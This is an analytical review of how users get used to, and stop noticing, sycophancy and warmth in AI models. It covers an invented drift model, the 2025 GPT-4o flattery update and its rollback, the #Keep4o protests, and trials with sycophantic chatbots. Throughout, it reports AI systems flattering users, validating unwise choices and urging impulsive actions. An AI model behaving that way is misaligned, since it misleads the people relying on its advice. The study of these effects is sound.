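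Mistakes are more likely to produce feedback, such as code that does not run or a restaurant that turns out to have closed. As factual mistakes become rarer, users might therefore suspect them less and miss more of those that remain. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that people can miss rare targets even without feedback if they know the targets are rare. So a user who has read that a new assistant seldom makes mistakes might check its answers less carefully.

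These predictions assume that users are judging the replies at all. Participants in the dot experiments had to judge every dot as "blue" or "not blue", whereas someone asking for help with a lease is thinking about the lease. If she never asks whether a reply is flattering, she will not notice that she has been calling fewer replies flattering, and will have no reason to adjust her criterion.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked an AI system's suggested labels for ten emissions tables. The accuracy of the first three sets of suggestions had no effect on how people handled the next seven, so the experiment does not show that early exposure shapes later judgments. People with more favorable views of AI did leave more errors uncorrected. But the task was short, and we can learn little from it about someone who has used an assistant daily for two years.

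Rarity could also affect the people companies pay to look for failures. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labeling images generally missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced these errors. But in one condition where only 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining more judgments raised the miss rate. If raters were that likely to overlook a rare form of flattery, adding raters to a majority vote would make a company miss even more of it.

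## Why slow change draws less complaint than sudden change

Companies update their assistants many times a year, so the behavior users get used to keeps changing. If what users consider normal shifts with these updates, the speed of a change could affect complaints as much as its size does. Researchers have measured one such drift, a rise in relationship-seeking by AI models.

### A model of drift

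The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it is not fitted to data on real users.

Let x be how much an assistant flatters people, on a scale that starts at zero, and let b be the users' baseline, which also starts at zero. Each month the baseline moves a share a of the way toward the current behavior:

next month's b = b + a × (x − b)

People complain when behavior x exceeds the baseline b by more than a margin m. Suppose a is 0.2 and m is 8.

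If flattery rises by 1 point a month, the gap between it and the baseline is 1 point in the first month. The baseline then closes a fifth of the gap, leaving 0.8, and flattery rises by another point, so the gap becomes 1.8. The next two gaps are 2.44 and 2.95. The gap eventually settles at g/a, where g is the monthly rise and a is the fraction of the gap that the baseline closes each month. Here that is 1/0.2 = 5 points. A fifth of 5 is 1, so from then on the baseline rises as fast as flattery does. Because 5 is below the margin of 8, nobody complains, however far flattery rises in total.

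Now suppose the company adds 20 points in one update. The gap immediately becomes 20, and people complain. The assistant stays just as flattering over the following months, but the gap shrinks to 16, 12.8, 10.2, 8.2 and then 6.6, so the complaints stop in the fifth month.

In this model, a steady rise draws complaints only if g/a is more than m, which here means a rise of more than 1.6 points a month. The spacing of updates matters too. A company that adds 1 point of flattery every month gets no complaints. If it adds 6 points every six months instead, the average pace is the same, but the gap right after each update is 6, then 7.6, then just under 8, and the fourth update takes it to 8.1 and brings complaints.

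People probably do not judge only by what they are used to, however. So let users compare the assistant with a mixed standard, using rounded versions of Bear and Knobe's weights for the average and the ideal:

standard = 0.7 × b + 0.3 × ideal

The ideal stays fixed at zero, and everything else is as before. The table gives the gap between the assistant's behavior and whatever users judge it against. Users complain when the gap is above 8.

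| Month | Slow rise, baseline only | Jump of 20, baseline only | Slow rise, mixed standard | Jump of 20, mixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

People now start complaining about the slow rise in month 16. By then flattery has reached 16 and the baseline has reached 11.1. The standard is 0.7 times the baseline, or 7.8, so the gap between flattery and the standard is 8.2. Complaints about the sudden jump now last until month nine instead of month five.

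Even a partly fixed ideal therefore limits drift. If the baseline catches up with the behavior completely, a gap of 0.3 × x still remains, and it passes 8 once flattery passes 26.7. A company could get closer to that limit by moving more slowly, but it could not go beyond it without complaints. At half a point a month, complaints would start only in month 42, with flattery at 21. If the ideal had a weight of only 0.1, the limit would be 80, and if the ideal moved along with the assistant, there might be no limit at all.

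A lot therefore depends on whether people's ideals change. The moral views that Deutchman and colleagues measured barely changed, but people may hold their ideals about how warm software should sound much less firmly.

### Watchdogs and gradual cheating

Gino and Bazerman (2009) report the best-known experiments on this question in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They showed participants pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money in it, and asked them to approve or reject each estimate. To approve one, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth.

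In the first study, 76 people had to decide whether to approve estimates of the money in a jar, which always held about $10. For half of them, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The last six rounds were identical for everyone, but people who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of the inflated estimates, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

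Participants in that study had a financial reason to approve inflated estimates, because they earned 4% of every estimate they approved and risked a $5 penalty only if they were caught in a random check. So in the fourth study, Gino and Bazerman paid 65 people $1 for each correct decision. Approval of the inflated estimates fell to 19% when the estimates had risen gradually and 3% when they had jumped.

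The reported results fit the drift model closely. Even the people who saw the sudden jump approved more of the inflated estimates over time, from 3% in the first round after the jump to 37% in the sixth, much as complaints fade in the model.

However, there are serious doubts about this paper. GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reports that Francesca Gino became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, after accusations of unethical behavior. Gino has denied wrongdoing. In Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators state where the data in their joint papers came from, Max Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of this paper's studies, and that he never had the raw data and cannot reproduce the results.

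None of that proves that these data were false. A note that Bazerman added in February 2025 is more damaging. Bazerman had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and wrote of having "lost faith in the paper's claims". A finding shouldn't count as support for the model, however well it fits, when an author no longer stands by it and a replication has failed.

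Independent research on related questions gives the idea little support. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Anna Rose, Jacob Rose and colleagues (2020) asked auditors, a good group to test because their job is to check companies' accounts, to evaluate executives' decisions about reporting earnings. The auditors saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone, but including a slippery slope in the scenario made no difference to their judgments. However, the slope was a single minor rule violation before the earnings decision, not a long series of small steps, so an auditor who ignored it could still miss a figure that rose by 4% a round.

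*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments on people's own conduct. Participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had already taken part in minor corruption. This suggests that small steps don't always make the next one easier, though the experiments don't show how observers would judge the participants.

Observers may even do the opposite of what the model assumes, looking ahead rather than back. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, found that people expect someone who has done one immoral thing to behave worse later. A user who reasons this way about a company might take a small increase in flattery as a sign of worse to come and object early. The model can't represent someone who complains about where a trend is heading.

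### When unusual weather stops being worth mentioning

Stronger evidence that baselines move comes from research on weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzes 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted the tweets about weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year.

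People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but how unusual it had to be depended on the weather they had experienced recently. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the old average drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five years in a row of such cold. Interest in unusual heat in humid places seemed to fade even faster, although those estimates were less precise.

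Moore and colleagues worked out from these patterns that people were using the weather of two to eight years earlier as their baseline, with the years two to four back counting most. They then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century under continued high emissions. The projected warming was very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and on average 26% of years seemed cooler than expected. This is the drift model's settled gap on a national scale, because the baseline keeps rising with temperatures and the distance between the two stays small.

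To check whether people had also stopped minding the temperatures, the researchers used software to score the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusually cold weeks and unusually hot and humid weeks made the mood worse. The effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures, so people had adjusted their expectations without becoming more comfortable.

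If users respond to assistants in the same way, complaints about refusals could disappear even though the refusals annoy people as much as ever. Moore and colleagues point out that policy tends to advance when the public pays attention to a problem, and that governments have little reason to act once people stop noticing it. Regulators who rely on complaints about AI could likewise see little reason to act.

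Tweets about the weather are limited evidence of how people judge misbehavior, because someone who remarks on the cold isn't accusing anyone or deciding whether a cold week is acceptable. The study also measured repeated exposure to unusual temperatures, and did not compare a slow change with a sudden one of the same size. It supports the part of the model in which people's baseline catches up with what they experience, but not the claim that people forgive gradual wrongdoing.

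We also can't tell from the five-year figure how fast users adjust to an assistant. The third week of January comes once a year, so in five years a person has only five chances to learn what it is like now. Someone who uses an assistant daily might read more than five replies in a morning, and so might adjust faster. But nearly everyone can tell when they are cold, while a user who does not recognize flattery may not learn much from any number of examples.

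### Users who never knew the earlier assistants

So far the model has covered a fixed group of people who remember earlier versions, if only faintly, but new users have no such memories. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called a similar problem in fishery research "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea and measured losses from there. Stocks could then shrink over several generations while each generation saw only a modest decline.

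The drift model can include turnover among users. Suppose that 5% of users leave each month, and that their replacements treat the assistant's current behavior as normal. Existing users still close a fifth of the gap between their baseline and the assistant's behavior each month, and newcomers arrive with no gap, so the average baseline closes 0.2 + 0.05 − (0.2 × 0.05), or 24%, of the gap each month. If flattery rises by 1 point a month, the average gap settles at 1/0.24, or about 4.2, instead of 5. That difference is small, but turnover has a larger effect on the ideal, which is the fixed part of the standard. If the departing users thought an assistant should never flatter and the newcomers have no view, the ideal weakens each month and the limit on drift rises.

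But newcomers to AI bring standards they learned from people. The woman with the café plan took her baseline from people like her accountant, much as Niszczota and Antoniou's participants applied a human norm to a language model. A newcomer could therefore judge an assistant more harshly than someone who has used one for two years, at least while most people still learn what advice sounds like from other people. Someone who has asked assistants for advice since childhood may be more like Pauly's young scientist.

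Nobody can go back and count the fish of a century ago, but users and companies can keep an assistant's old replies. If the brother saved the answer he got two years ago, he can put the same question to today's version and compare the two answers instead of relying on his memory, which the moving baseline distorts. Few people would do this unprompted, so the task probably falls to researchers, journalists, or the companies themselves.

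### Making slow change visible

Gradual change can fail to impress people even when they see a good record of it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether presenting the data differently could help. They told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters where residents skate on the lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the two sets of graphs so that the trends were equally strong.

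On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the yes-or-no graph of the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5, while people who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The people who saw the lake data also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did, even though they hadn't seen the temperatures. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment, when they added a trend line to the temperature graph, and when they used records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

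Liu and colleagues think this is partly because yes-or-no data look as if something suddenly changed. In another experiment, with 398 people, 73% of those who were shown the lake graph said it contained a point where the pattern shifted, compared with 56% for the temperature graph. Neither graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. Participants who saw a shift rated the impact higher than the rest did (7.6 versus 6.7), but this comparison alone can't show that seeing the shift caused the higher rating.

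They also built a statistical model that estimates how likely it is that the pattern in the data changed in each year. The model made the same mistake as the participants. A gradual rise in temperature is easy to attribute to normal variation between winters, but a run of years when the lake froze followed by a run when it didn't looks more like a change in how often it freezes.

Testers could build a similar display for assistants by giving each new version the café plan and recording whether it mentioned that the rent was more than the café could earn. A chart of average flattery might rise from 5.1 to 5.3 to 5.4 without bothering most people, but a row reading "yes, yes, yes, no, no" would be much harder to ignore. The test question also works as a fixed standard, because whether the reply mentions the rent does not depend on what users have come to expect.

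This remedy works partly by creating an illusion of sudden change. Readers of the row would probably blame the fourth version, even though the assistant might have become a little less candid with each release and only crossed the line at the fourth. Whoever chooses the question also decides where that line falls, so a company could pick a question its assistant will always pass. It would be fairer to publish results for many questions, along with the underlying scores. Liu and colleagues measured what people thought just after looking at a graph, so we don't know whether such a display would lead anyone to complain, or whether people would get used to it too.

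Accountants have already had to deal with small changes that add up. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), guidance from staff at the US securities regulator, gives the example of a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. Each year the company looks only at the new $20, decides it is too small to matter and leaves it uncorrected. By the fifth year the liability is overstated by $100. The staff knew of real companies that had let errors build up this way until removing them would have distorted a year's results. Some then argued that the errors should stay on the books forever.

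The SEC staff responded by requiring companies to measure both the error added this year and the total error so far, and to correct their statements if either is large enough to matter. AI companies could similarly compare each new version of an assistant with the previous one and with a fixed reference, such as an early version or a written standard. Comparing consecutive versions catches sudden changes, but catching gradual drift requires the fixed reference. In the model, a company that compared only consecutive versions would see a change of 1 point every month and never find anything wrong.

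Correcting a long drift would itself be a sudden change. Suppose flattery rises by 1 point a month for 30 months, and the company then notices and resets it to zero. If users judge only by what they are used to, their baseline is about 26 by then, so the corrected assistant is 26 points below it. If they object to a much colder assistant than usual as readily as to a much more flattering one, they will complain about the correction for six months, even though they never complained about the drift.

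## Defaults as reference points: the two GPT-4o reversals

In 2025 OpenAI twice made a sudden change to how ChatGPT talks to people, and both times it backed down within a week. In April an update made GPT-4o, then the default model, more flattering, and users complained. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less, and users complained again. One explanation is that people had come to treat GPT-4o's usual manner as the standard and disliked departures from it in either direction, but explanations unrelated to habit also fit both episodes.

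### Why people stick with defaults

A reference point is whatever people compare alternatives with, and a default can easily become one. Changing a setting takes effort, so many people never do it. They may also read the default as a recommendation, since the company presumably thinks an assistant should talk that way. People also tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion.

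Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found that defaults shifted people's choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the default seemed to carry a recommendation or to represent what people already had. But journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates averages like this one. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, reanalyzed more than 200 studies of nudges, meaning changes in how a choice is presented. Correcting for that bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. This is a good reason to doubt the 0.68 figure, but it does not show that defaults have no effect, because the reanalysis covers nudges of every kind, including some that are probably weaker than defaults.

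These studies measured what people choose, not what they think is proper. Loss aversion is more directly relevant to complaints. Suppose 100 people use an assistant. Fifty would like it warmer and fifty would like it cooler, all by the same amount, and everyone feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain. If the company makes it warmer, fifty people gain 1 point each and fifty lose 2, for a total of −50. Making it cooler also gives −50. With these invented numbers, a change does more good than harm only when more than two-thirds of users prefer it.

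### April 2025: more praise than usual

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first reversal. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and did little to announce it. By Sunday the company had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

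OpenAI said that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. People could object to that without comparing it to what they were used to, because encouraging someone to act on an angry impulse can do harm.

Before the release, OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Those users were used to the old GPT-4o too, so if people disliked any departure from a familiar default, the trial should have gone badly. Perhaps users enjoyed the update's praise at first but tired of it over several days. OpenAI later said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, including the ratings that had helped to produce the update. Or perhaps most users were mildly pleased and a minority were appalled, which an average rating would hide.

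In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities.

### August 2025: less warmth than usual

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new default model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. The test result may exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, but the trials also found less sycophancy.

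On August 7, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's team. One user's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on August 8 to let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o.

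At first, many of those subscribers had to turn on a setting for older models to find GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI soon dropped that requirement. In a post that SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted on August 13, Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew the model again.

OpenAI then moved GPT-5 partway back toward the old manner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as promising small touches such as "Good question" and saying that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In a forum post titled *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in its responses.

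In January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. But OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, who had to select it in place of the default. Inertia would keep the figure low even if many more people had liked GPT-4o better, so the figure is weak evidence that the rest had come to prefer the newer models.

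Meanwhile, OpenAI kept changing the default. It made GPT-5.2 "more conversational" on January 22, 2026, and "more measured and grounded in tone" on February 10. Someone who never touched the settings could have seen its tone change twice in three weeks.

### What the protesters wanted back

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first days of the protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers marked each post for ten kinds of content. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks; 6% did both. More than half fit none of the ten categories.

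Lai then searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and phrases about users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also mentioned rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% mentioned rights. People who call a change "forced" may be more likely to mention rights anyway, so this does not show that losing the choice caused the protest.

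Still, some of the anger was clearly about OpenAI's conduct. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. A person could make that complaint even if they thought GPT-5 was the better model. It is also weak evidence about misbehavior in the sense used so far, because the user is accusing the company, not the assistant, of doing wrong.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them by theme, reason and demand. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each could count toward two categories:

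| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Shared history and continuity matter mainly to people who have used a model for a while. Someone trying both models for the first time could still prefer GPT-4o's style. The posts contain both attachment to the familiar and ordinary preference, and we can't tell which mattered more by counting them. Wu had no category for missing the praise, so we also don't know how many of these people wanted flattery back. The most common demand, in 46% of the posts that demanded anything, was for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions. Restoring or keeping access came second, at 42%.

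Posting peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o with two weeks' notice, although the protest should have been smaller by then if people simply get used to a new default. Paying users had been able to keep using GPT-4o since August, so they had little reason to adjust to a new baseline. The retirement was also final, which gave people a stronger reason to post.

Both sets of posts come from people who chose to protest in public. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Wu's coding is also provisional. So far one person has independently checked 200 posts, and only the coding of reasons.

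### Had the models really changed?

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They scripted the user's side of 14 emotional conversations, including one with a lonely retiree and one with a teenager who self-harms. They ran each script five times with three OpenAI models, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

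| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy among the three models were too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.115). The newer model was better at detecting danger and more willing to give advice that the scoring rules reserved for professionals. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken this change for a loss of empathy.

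Their evidence does not go that far. They tested GPT-5-mini, not the main GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o. They told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference that people noticed in ChatGPT. The AI judge belongs to the first author's company, and no human experts scored the same replies for comparison. Most scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for one model to score higher than another. The empathy score roughly measured whether a reply recognized and validated someone's feelings, and a reply can do that without the chattiness and emoji that people may have missed about GPT-4o.

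Surge AI, a company that supplies AI labs with human evaluations and training data, ran a more direct comparison. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on topics such as life advice and venting, and saw replies from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied. If people liked the two models equally, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in eight, treating each conversation as independent, though Surge AI calls the result a clear preference.

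The evaluators flagged some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, so the protesters had noticed a real difference in manner. Even so, the evaluators liked GPT-4o at least as much as GPT-5.

Loss aversion matters most when preferences are almost evenly split. If every preference is equally strong and losses count double, as before, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would score 43 − (2 × 48) = −53 for every 100 conversations. Had GPT-5 come first, switching to GPT-4o would score 48 − (2 × 43) = −38. Both scores are negative, so OpenAI might have faced a protest whichever model it had started with.

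Hiding the models' names prevents evaluators from choosing a reply out of loyalty to a name, but they can still favor the style they are used to. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, and many of the evaluators had probably used it. Some may have preferred its replies because they expected an assistant to sound that way.

### Change or level?

The two reversals make it hard to believe that users as a group simply want as little flattery as possible. It is much less clear that users judged each model against the one they were used to.

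People might instead have always wanted a moderate amount of warmth. Suppose their ideal is 5 on a ten-point scale, and that GPT-4o's warmth is normally 5, the April update raises it to 8, and GPT-5's warmth is 2. They would object to both changes even if they had never used an assistant before.

How long complaints last could separate the two explanations. Complaints should fade if people's baseline moves, as in the drift model, but continue if their ideal is fixed. OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days and gave paying users GPT-4o back within a week, so neither episode lasted long enough to tell. Free users would be a better test because they lost GPT-4o in August and did not get it back, but neither Lai nor Wu compares them with paying users.

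The complaints may also have come from different people, with users who dislike flattery complaining in April and users who like warmth complaining in August. Each group could have been judging the amount of flattery by its own fixed taste, not against a reference point. Lai's and Wu's posts begin in August, so they cannot show whether the same people had complained in April.

The August reversal is also hard to interpret because the launch had other problems. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi lists severe temporary usage limits among them, along with a faulty router, the component that decides which model answers a question. A user whose difficult question went to a weaker model had good reason to miss GPT-4o, even if she cared little for its compliments.

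### Three years of Reddit posts

A longer record might show whether users are becoming more demanding in general. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI, from October 2022 to December 2025. A language model labeled the posts that named a single AI system by whether they were positive, negative or neutral toward it. In a sample of 150 posts, its labels matched the majority view of three human raters fairly well.

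The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the neutral share fell from about 45% to 33% and the positive share barely changed. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that after GPT-5's release, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades increased, then declined after GPT-5.1 came out. People may have adjusted, or they may have liked GPT-5.1 better.

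We would expect the long rise in criticism if experience makes people harder to please. Criticism also grew steadily during the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when there was no new flagship model to resent. But that growth could also have come from the novelty wearing off, without anyone's standards rising.

Posts about Anthropic instead became more favorable from late 2023 to late 2025, with negative posts falling from 49% to 27% and positive ones rising from about 20% to 35%. People who used Claude were gaining experience too, so experience alone can't explain both trends. Claude might have improved faster than its users' demands grew, while ChatGPT improved more slowly than its users' demands. But unless someone measures product quality separately, the theory of rising demands could explain a trend in either direction.

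Changes in what people post about could also produce these trends. Anthropic released Claude 4 and made its programming tool, Claude Code, widely available at the same time, and the discussion shifted toward coding. Suppose 20% of posts about coding are negative and 55% of all others are. If coding grew from 17% of the discussion to 80%, the negative share would fall from 49% to 27% without anyone changing their mind. The totals of 49% and 27% are real, but the other proportions are invented to match them.

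A change in membership could have the same effect. Early members of a forum about a new technology are often enthusiasts, and later members may join to report a problem. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not follow individual users over time, and they note that people who discuss AI on Reddit are probably more technical than most users.

Many of the negative posts were about prices, usage limits and outages, not how an assistant behaves. The sharpest turn against any model in the data followed the release of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, largely because heavy demand kept people from using it.

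## Warmth and flattery: what trials lasting days or weeks found

Trials can separate changes in users from changes in the product, which posts about ChatGPT can't do. Researchers randomly assign each person a chatbot, keep its behavior the same for days or weeks, and ask the same questions repeatedly along the way. Together, trials that several teams ran in 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on all three senses of getting used to an assistant: reacting less to its habits, expecting them, and accepting them.

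### Warmth loses some of its appeal

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the longest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To test what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its users, they used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in one direction. Adding the vector to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made the model joke, claim feelings and life experiences, and take a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The team made five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 was the unmodified model.

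The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated government policy. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 in total. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

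The fall looks like habituation. General boredom with the study can't explain it, since ratings of the cold versions were rising at the same time. People also rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout, so they seem to have tired of the manner and not of the help. But the fall was small, at 3 points out of 100, and the study didn't test whether the old reaction returned after a break from the chatbot.

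The rise for the colder versions suggests that people can come to like a cool assistant more after a few weeks, so some complaints about a newly cool one, like those in the protest over GPT-4o, might fade. But the participants had not recently lost a warmer chatbot, so they had no such loss to resent.

People liked moderate warmth best, at a strength of about +0.5, and liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues write that too much warmth backfires "especially over longer time horizons". If exposure had raised the amount of warmth people considered normal, the warmest version should have become relatively more popular over the month.

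Participants found their chatbots less engaging over the month but were no readier to give them up. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster for people with warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose their chatbot. Meanwhile, participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

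By the end, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had only one session, and a month later the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to that inclination. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to read too much into a weaker reaction, because a user may hardly notice an assistant's warmth any more and still protest when a company takes it away.

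### Agreement seems to last better

An assistant can be warm in manner and still tell someone that the rent is too high. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with users, not how warm it was. They ran five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. In the trial, one group used a sycophantic chatbot, another used a neutral one, a third used one that challenged the user's views, and a fourth used none. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone.

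Participants in the chatbot groups had twelve conversations about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a chatbot that agreed with everything could do some harm.

People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than people with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. These advantages lasted, and the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. It grew faster in the sycophantic group, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. These results give little support for habituation, at least over twelve conversations.

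It also seems to contradict the British trial, where participants felt less and less understood, especially with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. The trials differ in several ways that could matter. Half of the British participants were debating policy, which gives a chatbot little to understand about them, and the two trials used different models.

Another possibility is that people get used to an assistant's friendly manner faster than to its agreement. A joke or a cheerful opening is much the same on the twentieth day as on the first, but agreement, such as "you were right to stop calling her," responds to a new problem each time. If so, the brother in the café example could stop noticing that his assistant calls every plan thoughtful and still enjoy being told that his latest decision was sound. Neither trial tested this.

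People can prefer agreement after only a short conversation. In another of the five studies, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

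Participants chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, and the British results suggest that people can overrate a warm manner at first. Many participants had presumably used assistants before, so the study can't show whether they would have made the same choice without that experience.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a problem and rate the importance of various kinds of support from either someone close to them or an AI system. People valued care and validation much more from the person than from the AI, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations respectively, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet when 391 other people discussed a problem with a chatbot, the sycophantic version made them feel more cared for and validated than the neutral one did. So most participants in a trial can choose flattery even if most people don't go to an assistant for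 validation.

### Flattery can pass for honesty

The brother discounts praise because he has learned to expect it. That requires recognizing it, and many people seem not to.

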